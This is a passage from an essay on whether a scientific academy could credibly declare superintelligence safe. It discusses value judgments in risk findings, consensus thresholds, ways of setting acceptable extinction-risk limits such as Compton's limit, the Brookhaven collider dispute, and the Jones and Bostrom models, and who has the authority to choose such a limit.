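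Betz takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. In its guidance, the IPCC instructs scientists to match the form of a finding to how much they know. They may give a full probability distribution for a process they understand well, but only an order of magnitude, or whether a quantity will rise or fall, for one they understand less well.

Douglas had already considered this kind of answer in a 2009 book. She argued that an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that a scientist who treats this possibility as unimportant has made a moral judgment about the consequences. Betz replies that some doubts are too remote for policymakers to worry about, such as the logical possibility that everyone is wrong about coal.

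Betz is probably right that scientists can always find something to say with little risk of error, but it may not be useful. A committee could say with complete confidence that superintelligence might or might not cause human extinction, but governments already know that. To tell them more, the committee would have to make a claim that could be wrong, and its members would have to decide how much risk of error to accept.

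*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging on political grounds when an unhedged claim would depend on standards that people do not widely share. The claim "superintelligence is safe" fits this description well, since people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about how much proof to demand.

Steele focuses on the form advisers' reports must take. A scientist's belief may be vague, but the report may require one of a few standard categories. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Suppose an academy committee is roughly 90% confident that the risk is acceptable, but cannot say whether its confidence is just above or just below that figure. "Likely" would be true in either case but might make a government too hesitant, while "very likely" might make it too confident. The committee could follow a fixed rule,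 such as always choosing the weaker term, but whoever wrote that rule would have decided to favor caution.

Most specialists now reject the ideal of keeping such values out of science, though the philosopher Matthew Brown notes that the question is not completely settled. Elliott concludes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that the ideal is very hard to maintain in its traditional form. Stamenkovic (2024) questions the rejection of the ideal, partly by building on Betz's work. Both sides want scientists to be open about their uncertainty, which limits how much the dispute matters for an academy. They disagree about whether openness removes the value judgments or only makes them smaller and easier to see.

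### Declaring a consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a "broad scientific consensus", so an academy might try to report only what scientists think, without judging safety itself. Even counting opinions would not be a purely factual task, because the academy would first have to decide what to count.

The academy would need to choose what share of experts makes a consensus. The dioxin pathologists settled for four out of seven, or 57%, while another committee might insist on 95%. A low threshold makes the academy more likely to announce a consensus on something false, while a high one makes it more likely that a few holdouts will block something true. Choosing the threshold therefore requires comparing C and D, just as declaring superintelligence safe does. Even when 95% of experts agree, the chance that they are right may be far below 95% if they all trust the same flawed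 test.

The wording of a survey can also hide agreement among experts. Suppose an academy asks 100 experts to answer "safe" or "not shown to be safe", and all of them think there is a 97% chance that superintelligence is safe. Sixty consider a false declaration of safety 20 times as bad as a needless delay, so they require a probability above about 95% and answer "safe". The other forty consider it 99 times as bad, so they require more than 99% and answer "not shown to be safe". The academy would report a divided field, although all 100 experts agreed on the probability. It could avoid this by asking for probabilities instead of verdicts.

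Next, the academy would have to decide who is an expert. Suppose 90% of 3,000 general AI researchers think superintelligence is safe, but only 40% of 200 specialists in AI safety agree. Across both groups, 87% think it is safe, so an academy that required 80% agreement would find a consensus if it asked everyone but not if it asked only the specialists. The specialists know more about the question, but many of them may have entered the field because they were already worried. Company researchers know the most advanced systems best but may have money at stake.

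Whether there is a consensus also depends on how undecided experts are counted. If 55% of experts say superintelligence is safe, 5% say it is not and 40% say they cannot tell, then 92% of those with an opinion think it is safe, but just over half of all the experts do. A simple count would also give the same weight to a researcher who had found a specific flaw in the main safety argument and one who felt vaguely uneasy. An academy could require its committee to answer every specific objection before declaring a consensus, but it would then have to decide when an answer was good enough.

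Finally, the committee would have to set the burden of proof for each safety test by deciding whether the company must show that the test is reliable or critics must show that it is not. The Statement on Superintelligence leaves the ban in place when scientists are divided, but that default does not settle who has the burden of proof for individual tests.

### What changes if the academy publishes a range

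An academy would avoid several of these choices if it published a range for the probability of catastrophe. It would not have to decide what share of experts makes a consensus, whether the evidence was strong enough to call superintelligence safe, or which side should prevail when the evidence was unclear. Governments would decide those things when they responded to the range. The academy could also report the estimates of general researchers and safety specialists separately instead of choosing between them.

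The committee would still have to decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe, whose estimates to include and how to classify doubtful evidence. It would also have to make the assumptions that the Red Book called "risk assessment policy".

The committee would also have to choose how wide to make the range. With the same evidence, a range it holds with 95% confidence is wider than one it holds with 80% confidence, so the wider range might cross a government's limit when the narrower one does not. The committee could reduce this problem by publishing both.

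Experience with climate forecasts suggests that ranges reduce the influence of values without removing it. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that climate scientists cannot separate their probabilities from social values, because their computer models contain decades of decisions about what was most important to predict. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker gives two reasons to think this influence is smaller than Winsberg suggests. Scientists often make such decisions for practical reasons, such as already having the code for one process and not for another. A broad range is also less sensitive to each decision than an exact probability, since a slightly different model would often produce the same range.

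In 2007 the IPCC's experts gave ranges for future warming that they considered only "likely" to be right. Several were wider than the ranges to which individual modeling studies had assigned a 90% probability. The experts had allowed for things the models left out, but they did not explain in detail how they set the widths.

Parker also describes a large climate study that advised users to rely on its probability distributions only between the 10% and 90% levels. That advice would be of little use for superintelligence, because governments most need to know about the unlikely disasters at the end of the distribution. Parker worries that scientists sometimes publish estimates of uncertainty they do not fully believe, because an established method produces exact figures and nobody has a good method for producing rougher ones. An academy under pressure to give a number could do the same.

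### Whose values should guide the assessors

If scientists cannot avoid some value judgments, one proposal is to let them use their own values and disclose them. Readers with different values could then work out whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that this is practical. He imagines someone who sees a truck coming and asks an expert whether there is time to cross the street. An expert who says "yes" has combined a belief about the truck with a view of how bad it would be if the person were hit, and may be unable to say how much each contributed. Winsberg concludes that scientists cannot give readers a list of their values, because the relevant values are preferences among a huge number of possible outcomes.

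The philosopher Stephen John has made a related proposal, that governments hear from several groups of scientists with different values. An academy could appoint one committee that was especially worried about catastrophe and another that was especially worried about delay. If both reached the same conclusion, it would be fairly secure. If they disagreed, the government would learn how much depended on values, but it would not have a ruling.

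Other philosophers want the values to come from the public, through surveys or discussions, or from the people who will use the finding. This is attractive for superintelligence because everyone would share the danger. But the public does not have a single view. If half thought C was 9 times D and half thought it was 999 times D, the average, about 500, would match neither group's view. Winsberg's objection also applies, since ordinary people could not state their preferences about every technical choice in an assessment. The objection is weaker against asking the public only for the ratio that decides the final verdict.

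Some would turn to ethicists instead. Ethicists might spot inconsistencies in how a committee treats future generations, for example, but they disagree about many of the same questions as everyone else.

According to *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017), the American sociologist and civil rights campaigner W. E. B. Du Bois wanted to keep values out of science altogether. He thought a democracy needs science that the public can trust, and that people will lose this trust if scientists let other aims shape their results. The same concern applies when a committee exaggerates a risk to protect citizens, because citizens who found out would have reason to discount its next warning.

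A legislature could also fix the values in law. It might require the academy to be 99% confident before declaring superintelligence safe, which would set C at 99 times D. The committee would then know its standard before it saw the evidence, and voters could press their representatives to change it. But lawmakers could not foresee every technical choice, and a general instruction to be cautious could go further than they intended. If assessors made five cautious assumptions that each doubled the estimated risk, the final estimate would be 32 times as high.

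Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that scientists should state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out which policies would suit different goals. An academy that put the probability of safety at 97% could report that this is high enough if a false declaration of safety is less than about 32 times as bad as a needless delay, but not otherwise. This only restates the probability, but it makes clear to a legislature exactly what it has to decide.

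## How an acceptable level of risk can be set

To set an acceptable level of risk in law, a legislature would need a way to choose a number. Analysts of other dangers have inferred limits from the risks people already take, asked people what they would accept, borrowed limits from comparable hazards, and weighed gains against losses. For superintelligence, these methods give acceptable chances of human extinction ranging from 97% to far less than one in a trillion.

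### Risks people already take

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr inferred acceptable levels of risk from people's behavior. He assumed that a society adjusts each activity by trial and error until the risks roughly suit the benefits, so that accident statistics show what people find acceptable. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit in dollars for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and skiing.

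People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times as high from activities they chose as from dangers others imposed on them. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr thought people judged other risks against the risk of dying from disease, and the risk from several popular sports was close to it. Disease killed about one American per million hours of life, or about 1% of the population a year. A thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, is a reasonable reading of Starr's limit for a danger that most people did not choose.

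The cube rule makes this limit very flexible. If superintelligence brought ten times the benefit of an ordinary technology, the acceptable risk would be 1,000 times as high, or 1% a year. Its promoters expect a far greater benefit than that. Trial and error also fails if an error kills the people who would have learned from it.

Starr's method also assumes that people know what risks they are taking. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers debate odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more. Their earlier use of chatbots does not show that they had accepted those odds.

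### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues instead asked people what level of risk was acceptable. Members of a civic organization in Oregon and their spouses rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power, and judged how much safer each ought to be. They thought most of the 30 were too dangerous as they stood, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that existing risks are acceptable. They would tolerate more risk from a more beneficial activity, but less if the danger was unfamiliar, involuntary or hard to control, and the danger from superintelligence would be all three.

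This method gives a number when people already live with a hazard. If the hazard kills 1 in 10,000 people a year and the public wants it ten times safer, the acceptable level is 1 in 100,000. Superintelligence has no existing death rate to adjust, so pollsters would have to ask for a probability outright. Polls on AI have mostly asked whether development should go ahead and under what conditions. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll, for example, could ask for proof of safety without saying how small a risk would count as safe.

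If a poll did ask for a number, the answers would depend on its wording. A 1-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth sounds negligible, but the same risk sounds serious when described as an average of 120 deaths, which is what it amounted to when the world had 6 billion people. Physicists once disagreed over this comparison.

### Limits for other hazards

Regulators have set numerical limits for some dangerous technologies. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

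A government could apply the nuclear figure to superintelligence and require that nobody's chance of dying from it exceed one in a million a year. But everyone would face this risk together, and with 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, far more than any regulator would knowingly allow from one power plant. A limit set to protect each individual may therefore be too lenient for a danger that could kill everyone at once.

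### Compton's limit

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000, last corrected 2015), the physicist Adrian Kent examined how scientists had handled such dangers, beginning with the atomic bomb. Researchers at Los Alamos had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Writers often misquote his limit as one in three million, which is nine times as strict.

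Kent could find no basis for the calculation. The Los Alamos report on the danger argued that a runaway reaction was physically unreasonable and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading figure in that work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that three in a million was about the highest risk he would accept. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1945, so this limit was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, in a war that had killed tens of millions.

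### The collider dispute

In 1999 some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. They thought it might produce a "strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would convert the ordinary matter around it until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars had survived, which put an upper bound on the danger.

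Wit Busza and three colleagues used the Moon's survival to bound the chance that the collider would cause a catastrophe during its ten-year run. In the first version of their paper, the bounds were about 1 in 5 billion, 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 10,000, depending on their assumptions. They wrote that even the two higher bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". Arnon Dar and two colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to obtain a bound of 1 in 50 million. They called it "safe and stringent" and added that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound, a run that long would more likely than not destroy the Earth.

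Kent objected, and Busza's group revised its paper. Improved calculations lowered each bound by a factor of ten, and the reassuring phrases disappeared. The group now wrote that it did "not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". Multiplying each bound by the 6 billion people then alive shows what was at stake:

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at the bound |
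|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favorable | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent tests a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. He argued that, since most people are averse to risk, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. He doubted that the collider would have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, one of Dar's coauthors, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

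Kent suggests that the physicists called a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable because they had ruled out the wrong hypothesis. If the collider had been almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival was therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but almost no evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk.

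Kent then derived a limit of his own from British rules for nuclear waste. The rules did not allow more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that would typically kill about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low when 6 billion lives are at risk, the chance of catastrophe has to be below:

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

That is one in a million billion. Kent thought the acceptable level should be much lower, because people are averse to risk and the figure leaves out the value of future generations.

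Kent's calculation treats the waste rule as a limit on total deaths, although the rule was written to protect the few people living near a site. If the intent was that nobody should face more than a one-in-a-million risk, the consistent limit for extinction is also one in a million, a billion times as high as Kent's. Aversion to large disasters is a reason to set the limit lower than that, but the waste rule does not determine how much lower.

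Kent also discusses an "asteroid test" that some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, had considered. Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. That natural risk is perhaps one in a billion a year, since an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity strikes about once in 100 million years and might not kill everyone. Kent sees no reason why an existing danger should justify adding another. The far larger number of deaths from natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

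According to Kent, the US government had authorized the collider partly because of the original paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek permission again after the paper was revised. The physicists had stopped judging what risk was acceptable, but nobody else had started doing so. Kent wanted governments to agree on limits on risk well before any risky experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment.

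### Weighing gains against losses

Kent concedes that his limits mostly leave out benefits. Decision theory brings them in. Let B be the gain if superintelligence goes well and L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, both compared with keeping the ban. If p is the chance of catastrophe, lifting the ban does more good than harm on average when:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + L), so the risk is worth taking only if:

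p < B/(B + L)

If the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, the highest acceptable chance is 1/1,001, or about 1 in 1,000. If the loss would be only as large as the gain, it is 50%. (The rule for how confident an academy must be has the same form, but there p was the probability that superintelligence is safe.)

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. By the formula, they are right if extinction would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good, because B/(B + L) is 10% when the loss is nine times the gain. Many people would say that it is. But their comparison with the nuclear industry does little to show how large the gain, B, would be. Other power stations can replace a reactor's electricity, but there might be no other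 way to get what superintelligence could provide.

### Jones on growth and Bostrom on timing

Economists can estimate B and L if they make strong assumptions. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) considered AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Jones calculated the highest risk worth taking as 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total well-being without the AI and U₁ is total well-being if it succeeds. This is the same as B/(B + L), since L is U₀ and B is U₁ − U₀.

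The answer depends mainly on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones found these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and life expectancy doubled to 200 years |
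|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. If γ is 2, an average American then already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited wealth could bring, so even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk of extinction. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because years of life are also what extinction would take away.

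Jones does not recommend any of these figures. In a simpler model, he assumes the risk of extinction is the same every year that people use the AI. With γ at 1 and an annual risk of 1%, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times the consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the best policy is never to use it. He calls both risk figures "completely made up".

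The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential 2014 book on superintelligence, reaches a much higher figure by counting years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to cures for aging and disease, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. The loss is then 40 years and the gain 1,360, so the break-even risk is:

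1,360 ÷ (1,360 + 40) ≈ 97%

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The break-even risk, at which launching would leave life expectancy unchanged, depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure aging. If people with 40 years left to live gained only 20 more, the break-even risk would be 20/60, or 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. A ban that lasts until scientists find superintelligence safe would allow a later launch, and waiting might make it safer. Suppose the risk today is 20% and people have a 2.5% chance of dying from other causes in the next year. If we ignore the small value of the year itself, waiting is better if the risk falls below about 18%, because 0.975 × (1 − 0.18) is about 0.80. So even when a 20% risk is far below the break-even level, it can still be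 better to wait.

Bostrom's fuller models include the option of waiting. They also account for people who care less about the distant future and for extra years being worth less in an already long life. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers would learn most with the actual system to study. Long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. When he adds imperfect safety tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date.

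People would also disagree about when to stop waiting. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year would wait that year only if the risk would fall from 20% to below about 11% in that time. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and Jones finds that poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. A single acceptable level of risk would have to override some people's interests.

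The paper drew strong objections. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing toward superintelligence "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that a full judgment would have to include important factors he left out, the largest being the interests of people who do not yet exist.

### Counting future people

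Kent roughly estimates that there would be 10¹⁷ future lives if 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years and each lived for a century. That is about 10 million times the number of people alive today, so he lowers his limit on acceptable risk from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year.

The same assumption would lower B/(B + L) in Bostrom's calculation from 97% to about one in a million if only the 8 billion people alive today benefited. At 1,360 years each, they would gain about 10¹³ years in total, while extinction would destroy the 10¹⁹ years of life in Kent's future.

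This assumes that later generations gain nothing from an early launch, which is roughly right if the ban is temporary, because they would have superintelligence anyway. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, they would gain too, and the acceptable risk could be high again. In Jones's models, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the cutoff. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives. Jones notes that his models leave out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, which a temporary ban preserves.

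A person who cares only about the present may therefore accept much more risk than someone who cares about humanity's future. Similarly, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to take even larger risks.

### Who sets the levels for AI now

In practice, AI companies set their own acceptable levels of risk and rarely express them as probabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". Most have done so with capability thresholds, which specify the model abilities that would require the company to add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk. The same ability may be harmless or dangerous depending on who can use the model and what defenses exist.

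Companies also define the thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' rules for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depended on what a model could do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depended on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had postponed defining a cyber threshold and dropped the category in February 2026.

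Anterola and colleagues propose expected annual harm as a common measure. They calculate it by multiplying the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm a successful attack would do. They could produce illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to set a defensible limit for biological weapons. A limit for superintelligence would be even harder to set, because nobody can count past attempts by a superintelligence to seize control.

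*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same criticism of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion.

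Some companies judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each of 20 successive models added a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, each might look acceptable compared with the one before it, but the total chance would be nearly 10%.

Governments have so far required companies to have criteria for acceptable risk without choosing the acceptable level for them. Companies can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with its AI law. A signatory has to define measurable tiers of risk, including for loss of control, explain which tiers it considers acceptable, and hold back a model that fails the company's own test. But the company proposes the tiers and may define them by capability alone. California and New York define a catastrophic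 risk partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but these thresholds do not limit how likely such harm may be.

### Proposed levels and current estimates

Estimates of the risk vary nearly as much as the proposed limits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers the chance of an AI catastrophe effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. The table uses two estimates between those extremes, Dean Ball's figure of 0.01% for a deadly AI takeover and the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

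| Basis of the limit | Highest acceptable chance | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, counting only people now alive | About 10⁻¹⁵ a year | Too high | Too high |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | Too high | Too high |
| Loss 1,000 times the gain | About 0.1% | Acceptable | Too high |
| Jones, γ of 2, faster growth | 4.9% | Acceptable | Just too high |
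| Jones, γ of 2, longer lives as well | 29% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Bostrom's simplest model | 97% | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Under either estimate, whether the risk is acceptable depends on the limit chosen. Better science could show which estimate is right, but people would still have to choose the limit.

### "Not safe yet" and "safe"

An academy might hope to avoid choosing a limit by ruling only that superintelligence is not safe yet. If its lowest credible estimate of the risk were above every limit that people seriously defend, it would not matter which limit was correct. The same reasoning could, in principle, support a ruling of "safe" if the highest credible estimate were below every such limit.

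In practice, the academy could not show that the risk is below every proposed limit. Kent's limits are far lower than evidence about a new technology could establish, and even meeting Compton's would require extraordinary confidence that the safety argument had no flaw. A favorable finding would more likely be something like "below 1 in 10,000". That bound would be low enough if the loss were 1,000 times the gain, but it is about 30 times Compton's limit. If the academy called this risk "safe", it would be choosing the looser limit over Compton's.

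Even a ruling of "not safe yet" could depend on which limit the academy uses. Suppose it found that the risk was at least 10%. That is above Compton's limit, the thousand-to-one limit and Jones's cutoff for faster growth with γ at 2. But 10% is below Jones's cutoff when people also live longer, and far below Bostrom's 97%. The academy could claim that every serious proposal leads to the same answer only if it excluded those last two.

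People who expect enormous benefits might still accept the ruling, because a risk can be worth taking without being safe, as when a dying patient has a dangerous operation. This defense works only if "safe" means that the risk is low. If it means that the risk is acceptable, as Lowrance proposed, the benefits must be considered, and Bostrom's objection applies again. The objection also applies if the law automatically continues the ban whenever the academy says "not yet". Bostrom stresses that about 170,000 people die every day, so he would not regard delay as neutral.

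People who put the risk very low object instead to the estimate itself. An academy that could not rule out either Ball's 0.01% or a figure of 10% would have no basis for declaring superintelligence dangerous. It could make the weaker claim that nobody has shown the risk to be below 1%, which could be true even if Ball is right. Someone who shares his view could fairly complain that the ban was continuing because of where the burden of proof lay rather than any evidence of danger.

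Even the weaker claim uses a limit, 1%, which is very lenient for the word "safe". Hardly anyone would call an airliner safe if it had a 1% chance of crashing, let alone a technology with a 1% chance of killing everyone. An academy could therefore say that superintelligence is "not shown to be safe" by relying on a value judgment that almost everyone shares, including many who would take the risk anyway.

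This advantage would disappear if the science improved. Suppose researchers showed that the risk was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000. Superintelligence would still be too dangerous by Compton's standard, but someone who thought the loss would be 1,000 times as large as the gain would be willing to go ahead. A verdict of "not yet" would then depend on a disputed choice of limit as much as a verdict of "safe" would.

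## Whether an academy has the competence and authority to set that level

People who agree on the evidence can still defend very different limits, so someone has to choose among them. The argument that an academy cannot rule superintelligence safe enough to build rests on the assumption that academies have authority only on questions of fact. That assumption needs support, because a legislature might gladly hand a hard choice to a respected group of scientists. One argument for it is about what scientists know, and another is about whom they answer to.

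### The argument from competence

1. To set an acceptable level of risk, someone has to weigh a possible harm against possible benefits and decide who should bear the harm.
2. Knowing how likely a harm is gives a person no special skill in that weighing.
3. Academies elect their members for achievement in research, which gives them knowledge of how harms come about and how likely they are.

Therefore, an academy has no special competence to set an acceptable level of risk.

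An avalanche forecaster may know that a slope has a 1-in-500 chance of sliding today. Some forecasters would ski it and others would stay at home, but neither preference is part of their expertise. The second premise is a little too strong, since people who study a harm often understand better than others what it is like to suffer it. A burns surgeon's view of fire safety deserves attention, for example. But nobody has seen the harm a superintelligence would do to its victims, and the researchers who know the technology best may also be unusually attached to it or afraid of it.

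Appointing economists and ethicists as well would only partly solve this problem. Economists can work out what a set of values implies. Jones, for example, calculated how much extinction risk faster growth would justify, but his answer depended on how much he assumed people gain from extra wealth. Ethicists can expose inconsistencies, but they disagree about the basic theory. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Most calculations that count future lives rely on that view. Whoever chose the ethicists could therefore strongly influence the level of risk the academy accepts.

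Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that academicians are no better than other people at setting the level. They might still be as good at it, and they would at least understand the estimate. A critic needs a further argument to show that they should not set the level.

### The argument from legitimacy

1. People exposed to a risk that others impose on them are owed a say in whether it is acceptable, through institutions that answer to them.
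2. Anyone who built superintelligence would impose a risk on everyone.
3. A national academy does not answer to the people exposed, because its members are chosen by their peers.

Therefore, an academy has no authority to accept the risk on their behalf.

The US academy calls itself "self-perpetuating" in the front matter of *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), a National Research Council report on nuclear waste. Choosing its own members protects the academy's scientific judgment from politicians, but citizens who dislike a decision can't vote those members out.

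Citizens do not elect the staff of regulatory agencies either, and legislatures often let those agencies decide how much risk is too much. But a US president appoints and can dismiss the head of the EPA. The agency must publish its proposals and respond to comments, and courts can strike down its rules. Congress could put an academy under the same duties, but the academy would then be another regulator and would lose much of the independence that made it attractive.

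If the public doesn't know the odds, scientists can explain them, and by the argument from competence the rest of the decision needs no scientific training. A more serious objection to letting the public decide is that people judge tiny probabilities badly and change their answers when a question is reworded. Experts can make these mistakes too. The physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider at first said that a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth was comfortable.

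The hardest objection to letting a legislature set the level is that it does not represent everyone at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if Congress accepted a 1% chance of human extinction, it would be accepting that risk for the other 96% as well. This objection applies to any national legislature acting alone, but it is not a reason to prefer a national academy, which is also national and has no voters. A treaty would give people in other countries some representation through their governments.

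No institution represents future people, who cannot vote or complain. Their claim to a say is puzzling in the case of extinction, because it is hard to describe people who never exist as having been denied one. The claim is clearer for people who would be born into a world that humans no longer controlled. A legislature can at least adopt a rule on behalf of future people, such as never imposing a risk on later generations that the present one would refuse for itself.

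### What "public buy-in" could authorize

The Statement on Superintelligence also requires strong public buy-in, but this would not supply the authority an academy lacks if voters did not know what risk they were accepting. Suppose an academy decides that a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable, finds that the risk is lower and announces that superintelligence is safe, without publishing the 1%. 70% of voters then vote in a referendum to lift the ban. Many of them would have taken "safe" to mean roughly what it means for an airliner. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Similarly, a patient who signs a consent form has not accepted a 1% death rate if the surgeon called the operation safe without disclosing that rate.

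People can sometimes authorize a procedure without seeing its results. Voters let central bankers set interest rates without knowing what those rates are, and a jury's verdict binds a defendant even though its reasoning stays secret. The public could likewise knowingly let an academy choose the acceptable level of risk. The Future of Life Institute's poll on who should make decisions about advanced AI suggests that many Americans might be willing.

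Voters can press for different central bankers after a bad decision, and appeal courts can overturn a jury's verdict, but nobody could reverse a decision that led to extinction. Public buy-in would carry far more authority if voters saw the risk level and the reasons for it before they voted. Even then, a majority would be accepting a risk of death on behalf of the minority who voted against it.

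### The Yucca Mountain mandate

Congress came close to giving an academy this kind of power in a dispute over nuclear waste. Some waste from reactors and weapons stays radioactive for more than a million years, and in 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for burying it. The EPA had spent about ten years writing a general safety standard for such sites, and a court had sent it back for revision. In 1992 Congress ordered the agency to write a new standard for Yucca Mountain alone, "based upon and consistent with" what the National Academy of Sciences found and recommended, as the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, recounted.

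The academy's 15-member committee held five open meetings and invited more than 50 scientists and engineers. Its chairman was Robert Fri, the president of a research institute on environmental economics. He recalled in the magazine Resources in June 1995 that neither the EPA nor the academy was used to scientists' findings constraining regulators. The agency would have to specify how much risk to allow, for how long and to whom.

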